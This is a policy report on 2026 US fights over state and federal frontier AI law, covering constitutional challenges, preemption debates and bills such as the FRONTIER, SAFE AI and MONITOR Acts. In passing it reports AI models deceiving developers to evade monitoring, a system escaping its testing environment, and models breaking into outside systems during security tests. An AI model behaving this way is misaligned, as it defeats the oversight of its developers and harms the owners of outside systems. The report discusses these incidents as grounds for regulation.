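The claim that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce rests on the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Critics of state AI laws argue that California is in effect regulating the whole country, because developers sell the same model everywhere.

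The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers did not claim that California was favoring its own farmers. They argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its main practical effects are outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule.

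The producers also claimed that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its benefits in California. They lost on this too, but only by 5 to 4, and the majority did not agree on a reason. Some thought judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Six justices still accepted that courts can strike down a law whose burdens are clearly excessive.

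The task force could therefore challenge a frontier law on this ground, but it would need evidence of a substantial burden. Such evidence would be hard to find while the laws mostly require documents that the largest developers already produce. California's law would be especially hard to challenge because many leading developers are based there. Illinois's audits would be somewhat harder to defend because they cover how a California company manages risk, although the state could answer that the company offers its models to people in Illinois.

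The First Amendment may offer a better argument. The order asks the Commerce Department to identify laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that a required safety framework also forces it to state an opinion on a disputed subject, catastrophic risk. California could reply that a framework describes the company's own safety practices, and courts usually allow states to require factual statements about a product.

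### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption make three main arguments. First, companies spend money complying with different state laws that they could spend improving their products. Second, a large state can set rules for the whole country, even though people in other states cannot vote in its elections. Third, the United States is competing with China. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, members of Congress warned that the country risks giving up "global AI dominance" to the Chinese Communist Party.

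The cost argument has some force against broad laws such as Colorado's 2024 law, which would have covered many ordinary businesses that use AI. It is weaker against the frontier laws, because the order says a patchwork of state laws is hardest on startups, and most of their duties apply only to large developers.

There are few estimates of the cost, and the best known is for privacy laws. In 2022 ITIF, which receives money from technology companies, estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion of that falling on small businesses. This probably overstates the actual cost, because fewer than half of the states have since passed such laws, and most of those laws share a common structure. No comparable public estimate seems to exist for the frontier AI laws.

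An estimate for the frontier laws would also have to separate the cost of differences between states from the cost of regulation itself. Suppose a developer spends $2 million to meet one state's requirements and another $100,000 to adapt its documents for each of two other states:

| | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Three state laws | $2.2 million |
| One federal law with the same duties | $2 million |
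| A moratorium with no federal law | Nothing |

A moratorium would save the full $2.2 million, but the patchwork argument justifies only the $200,000 that uniform rules would save. Supporters of the moratorium need another argument for the rest, such as the Evans letter's claim that existing general laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. Those laws can punish fraud or negligence after someone is hurt, but they do not require a developer to report that its model has been evading monitoring.

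The argument that one state should not rule the nation is stronger. California's lawmakers do not answer to voters in Ohio, yet Ohio residents use models built by companies that follow California's law. This is a good reason for Congress to set a national rule, but not for blocking California's law without one, because Ohio residents would lose whatever protection that law gives them and gain no say over the companies.

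The competition argument depends on whether state laws slow development. A requirement to delay or withdraw models could do that, as could limits on data centers. The frontier laws contain no such requirement, and reports and audits cost little compared with training a frontier model. The argument would apply better to SB 1047, which would have prohibited some releases. The administration's March framework left much for Congress to decide. Axios called it "more a list of priorities" than a concrete plan. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while lawmakers in states with AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

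### States kept legislating

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following spring with almost unanimous support. According to a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum quoted by ABC News, states introduced more AI bills in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. The count gives no sign that legislators stopped trying to pass AI laws, but it doesn't show how many bills would have passed without federal pressure.

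Many of the bills were narrower than before, covering subjects such as how chatbots treat children, and fewer tried to make developers answer for bias across the economy. Federal pressure may have contributed. In 2025 Michelle Maldonado, the Virginia Democrat whose bill on AI discrimination Governor Youngkin had vetoed, told Bloomberg Government, "I'm not intimidated, but we also have to be practical," and suggested concentrating on disclosure. But her bill had failed because of a state veto, and legislators had already learned from vetoes in other states to propose less. Colorado replaced its law under both state and federal pressure.

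The White House may have had more influence by contacting legislators directly. Axios reported in April that it was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. Some Republican legislators resisted. Thad Claggett of Ohio, who had joined 49 other Republican state lawmakers in a letter to the White House, said he would wait until his own AI bill was ready before asking for the White House's views on it.

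State officials also began using older laws against AI companies. On October 14, 2026, attorneys general from eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that they accused the company of violating state bans on unfair and deceptive business practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Because these bans apply to every industry, the House's 2025 moratorium would probably not have blocked the suits.

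## Federal frontier AI bills of 2026 and what they do to state laws

While federal agencies looked for ways to stop state AI laws, members of Congress began writing a federal law on frontier models. The main draft in June 2026 would have barred states from regulating the development of any AI model for three years. By December Congress had three serious frontier bills, all of which would leave stronger state laws in force. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." None of the proposals has become law.

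### The June draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the bargain behind it. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back preemption of state AI laws. Trahan agreed to back it, and Obernolte accepted federal safety rules in return.

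The draft ran to 269 pages, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and much of it dealt with subjects such as schools, jobs and research. Its main rules on frontier models were:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, would become a regulator with $100 million a year.
- Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and smaller ones with more than $50 million in revenue would at least have to publish a report on each new model.
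- Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Every six months, large developers would have to hire a private evaluator with a CAISI license to check whether they were obeying the law and whether their precautions were adequate.

Bullock found that some of the transparency rules repeat California's SB 53 almost word for word. Congress would therefore have applied those rules nationwide while preempting SB 53.

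The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the draft's definition of an incident left out an important case, models that deceive their developers to avoid monitoring. In the earlier example of a February 2027 incident, the company would not have had to report the deception to the federal government, and the state laws that require a report might no longer have applied. But the draft counted incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights, and SB 53 mostly does not count these.

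### Applying the preemption clause to three laws

The June draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development included training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after release, such as how companies offer a model to the public.

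SB 53 is the easiest law to classify because it singles out AI developers and regulates how they assess a model's dangers before release. The clause would almost certainly have displaced most of the law, though California might have kept its rules on incidents that occur after release.

A general negligence rule, which makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause, would have survived. It applies to drivers and doctors as well as AI developers, so it does not "specifically" regulate AI, even when someone sues over how a company trained a model. A state law that defined careless training for AI developers alone would have been much more vulnerable.

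Chatbot safety laws are harder to classify. If a state requires a chatbot to remind children that it isn't a person, a company can add a notice to its app without changing the model. But a ban on encouraging self-harm may force the company to retrain the model, which is a form of development. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to be unaffected, but Bullock thought some of them, including Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, might be preempted.

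Lawyers disagree because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating." The phrase is narrower than "relating to," which courts read very broadly. But Bullock thinks it is broader than the wording of the federal spam law, which preempts a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" commercial email. A judge applying the spam law's wording looks at the state law's text, but one applying the June draft's might look at what the law does.

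Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by what it does, so that states could not avoid preemption through clever drafting. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that companies can obey only by retraining their models is a rule about training. Judges could still disagree, as two appeals courts did over the gas bans in Berkeley and New York City.

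Some commentators argued that the clause applied only to the three state frontier laws and future ones like them. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office read it more broadly and expected it to preempt a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. Bullock expected it to preempt the Texas AI law and Colorado's 2026 replacement law as well.

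### The FRONTIER Act narrows the clause

On July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The sponsors listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are three Republicans and three Democrats. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license evaluators. The U.S. Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would enforce the act in court. A company's duties would grow with its size:

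| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports and a public report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Safety framework and a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

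The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws miss. A company that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need a safety framework under the federal bill, but its revenue would be below the states' threshold of $500 million a year.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the evaluators would judge both whether a company keeps its promises and whether its precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The second test is hard to apply but not necessarily strict. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes, even though the people who gain from it may not be the ones the disaster would hurt.

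### Emergency orders

On June 12, after the draft but before the bill, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model, Fable 5. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Export control law was not written for this purpose, and the company got no hearing first.

The July bill would create a procedure for such cases. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use:

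1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger is too close.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding of danger. The company can challenge a final order in court.

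If the company waited until day 10 to request a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors probably had the June order in mind, although their summary does not mention it. An administration could still try to justify export controls on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

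### What the July bill would leave to the states

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state duties on AI developers to make disclosures, undergo outside audits and report incidents, but only where those duties concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The bill expressly protects generally applicable laws and laws that protect minors from AI, so the negligence rule and a chatbot law for children would survive.

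The clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. The June clause would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, as Congress did with the three-year bar on internet taxes.

The narrower wording could override the mild state laws but leave room for a stricter one. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. A state could argue that the clause does not cover such a ban, because it is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would answer that such a ban obstructs the federal system of emergency orders.

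The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, but the preemption section includes no such delay. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, states could have lost the power to enforce their framework rules that day, while the federal frameworks would not have been due until January 1, 2028. A similar but longer gap followed the federal law on food labels.

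The states would have kept a role in enforcement, since their attorneys general could have signed up to receive reports and to sue for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill also took more wording from state laws. It restored deception to the list of incidents in language close to SB 53's, and it required auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit," a phrase that also appears in the Illinois law.

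The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but backed the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Bullock, who had judged the draft worse than no law, called the July bill the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

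The House did not act quickly on H.R. 9925. LegiScan's record for the bill shows only its referral to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### September and October: the Senate and Anthropic

By September the Senate was drafting its own framework. In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent evaluations and a federal floor. The coalition warned senators not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." The signers ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. Public Knowledge also signed, although it supported a House bill that would have set a ceiling on some state rules.

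On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Two weeks later, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

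On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The title of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* emphasizes that the draft applied only to risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use much the same threshold, but the draft was weaker in other ways. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a license, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

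*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model and defend the decision later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to win in court before it could stop a model. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company told The Next Web that this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

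### Three bills without a ceiling

In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte did not formally join it, though Trahan said they were still talking. The bill would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills now before Congress.

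Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which independent organizations evaluate each advanced model and the developer needs federal approval before releasing it. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require them at every AI company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

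The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

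The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address how quickly companies develop AI. CAISI could require companies to respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They see the bill's timetable as its biggest weakness because most of its rules would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

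On state law, Jacobs said, "Our proposal is a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | Regulator | Testing | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI | Licensed private evaluators | No clear power | Three-year bar on laws specifically regulating AI development |
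| FRONTIER Act (July) | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Yearly audits; licensed private evaluators for the largest companies | Temporary emergency orders, renewable | Permanent bar on rules about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Commerce Department | Private evaluators without licenses | Only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some; wording under revision |
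| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent organizations | Yes | Stronger laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | CAISI, with powers for the Secretary of Commerce | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, including emergency orders | Stronger laws stand |
| MONITOR Act (December) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent organizations | Yes; every release needs approval | Stronger laws stand |

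### Why the terms changed

Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026, seems to have helped persuade Congress to take frontier safety seriously. Trahan wrote that it was a reason for supporting the June draft, according to Bullock. The White House, which had dismissed national security risks from AI for months, then set up a voluntary program in which the National Security Agency would test models before release.

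Later incidents kept up the pressure. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, its cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Jacobs and Beyer both cited recent incidents when they released their outline. Members of both parties gave similar reasons soon after the events, which makes those reasons more credible, though they may not be the politicians' real ones.

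These events explain the demand for federal rules better than they explain the end of preemption. The June draft and the July bill both came after Mythos and would still have overridden state laws. The July bill was narrower mainly because of criticism of the draft, as the sponsors said. By mid-September a broad coalition wanted a federal floor, and wrote in a letter that the summer's incidents had shown companies could not be trusted to set the rules.

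The November midterms may have removed the remaining reason for a federal ceiling on state AI laws. In June, a Democrat had to offer preemption to get Republican support. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so their sponsors can now expect to need fewer Republican votes. Trahan's bill fits this explanation, since its November version lost the preemption clause and its Republican lead sponsor. But no sponsor appears to have cited the election as a reason, and Maloy, a Republican, also supports a federal floor that states can exceed.

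Public opinion probably made it politically riskier for legislators to defend preemption, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the incidents. Voters had sided against the data center industry in almost every local ballot measure decided by early November. A Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down, but the newsletter published it in December, after most of these bills were public.

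### Could states supervise the companies themselves?

Bullock argues that AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government could intervene as heavily as may then be necessary. States have far fewer experts and much less money for this, and the Constitution leaves national security to the federal government. An agency can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, so Bullock wants Congress to start regulating before a crisis, even if the first federal rules add little to the state ones.

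Bullock uses the Illinois audits as an example. AI companies will choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to cause them the least trouble. The law requires "generally accepted" standards but doesn't authorize any state agency to write detailed ones. A federal regulator could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of careless auditors. Similarly, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. The state can't demand more, but the June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

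The argument depends on the department wanting to use these powers. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns, but thinks the powers would still be worth having if a later crisis changed the administration's mind. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment think tank also values the FRONTIER Act as a way to build federal capacity.

However, the federal government can have a capable regulator without reducing the states' power to regulate. CAISI could license auditors while Illinois kept its audit law. The state laws already allow for federal regulation, since California may accept equivalent federal incident reports and Illinois may recognize equivalent federal rules.

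### How much should Congress preempt?

Bullock would accept federal rules on frontier audits, disclosure and incidents that replace state rules on the same subjects. The objection to the June draft was that it would have preempted much more state law. It threatened popular child safety laws without setting any federal child safety rules, which would have turned supporters of those laws against the bill.

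Bullock thinks the greater harm would have been to stop states from passing new laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As models become more dangerous, states may accept rules that were politically impossible in 2026. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A federal rule that was adequate in 2026 could therefore stay in place long after it became too weak, and no state could strengthen it.

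Supporters of a ceiling worry about the same future laws. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork. The three existing frontier laws are too similar to create much of a patchwork. But if twenty states each required their own audit, a company might have to show its most sensitive files to twenty auditors, and each additional person with access would make a leak or theft more likely. Congress could address this by preempting only separate state audits.

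The White House asked for broader preemption in its December 2025 order, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The administration's best argument is that heavy rules could slow American developers, and that rules that differ between states would slow them further. This argument is weaker against federal safety testing than against state laws, because testing would apply equally to every American developer. It is strongest against SAFE's limits on the pace of development, which foreign developers might not face.

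In practice, the administration has been less hands-off than this suggests. Some officials considered mandatory approval of frontier models, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. One argument for this approach is that the executive branch can act within weeks, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. Bullock responds that improvised decisions rest on doubtful legal authority, give companies little chance to defend themselves and can change whenever officials change their minds.

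Some critics thought the June draft did too little, even apart from preemption. The House Democrats' AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Bullock replied that no federal proposal had gone further at the time. The SAFE AI Act has since gone further, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.
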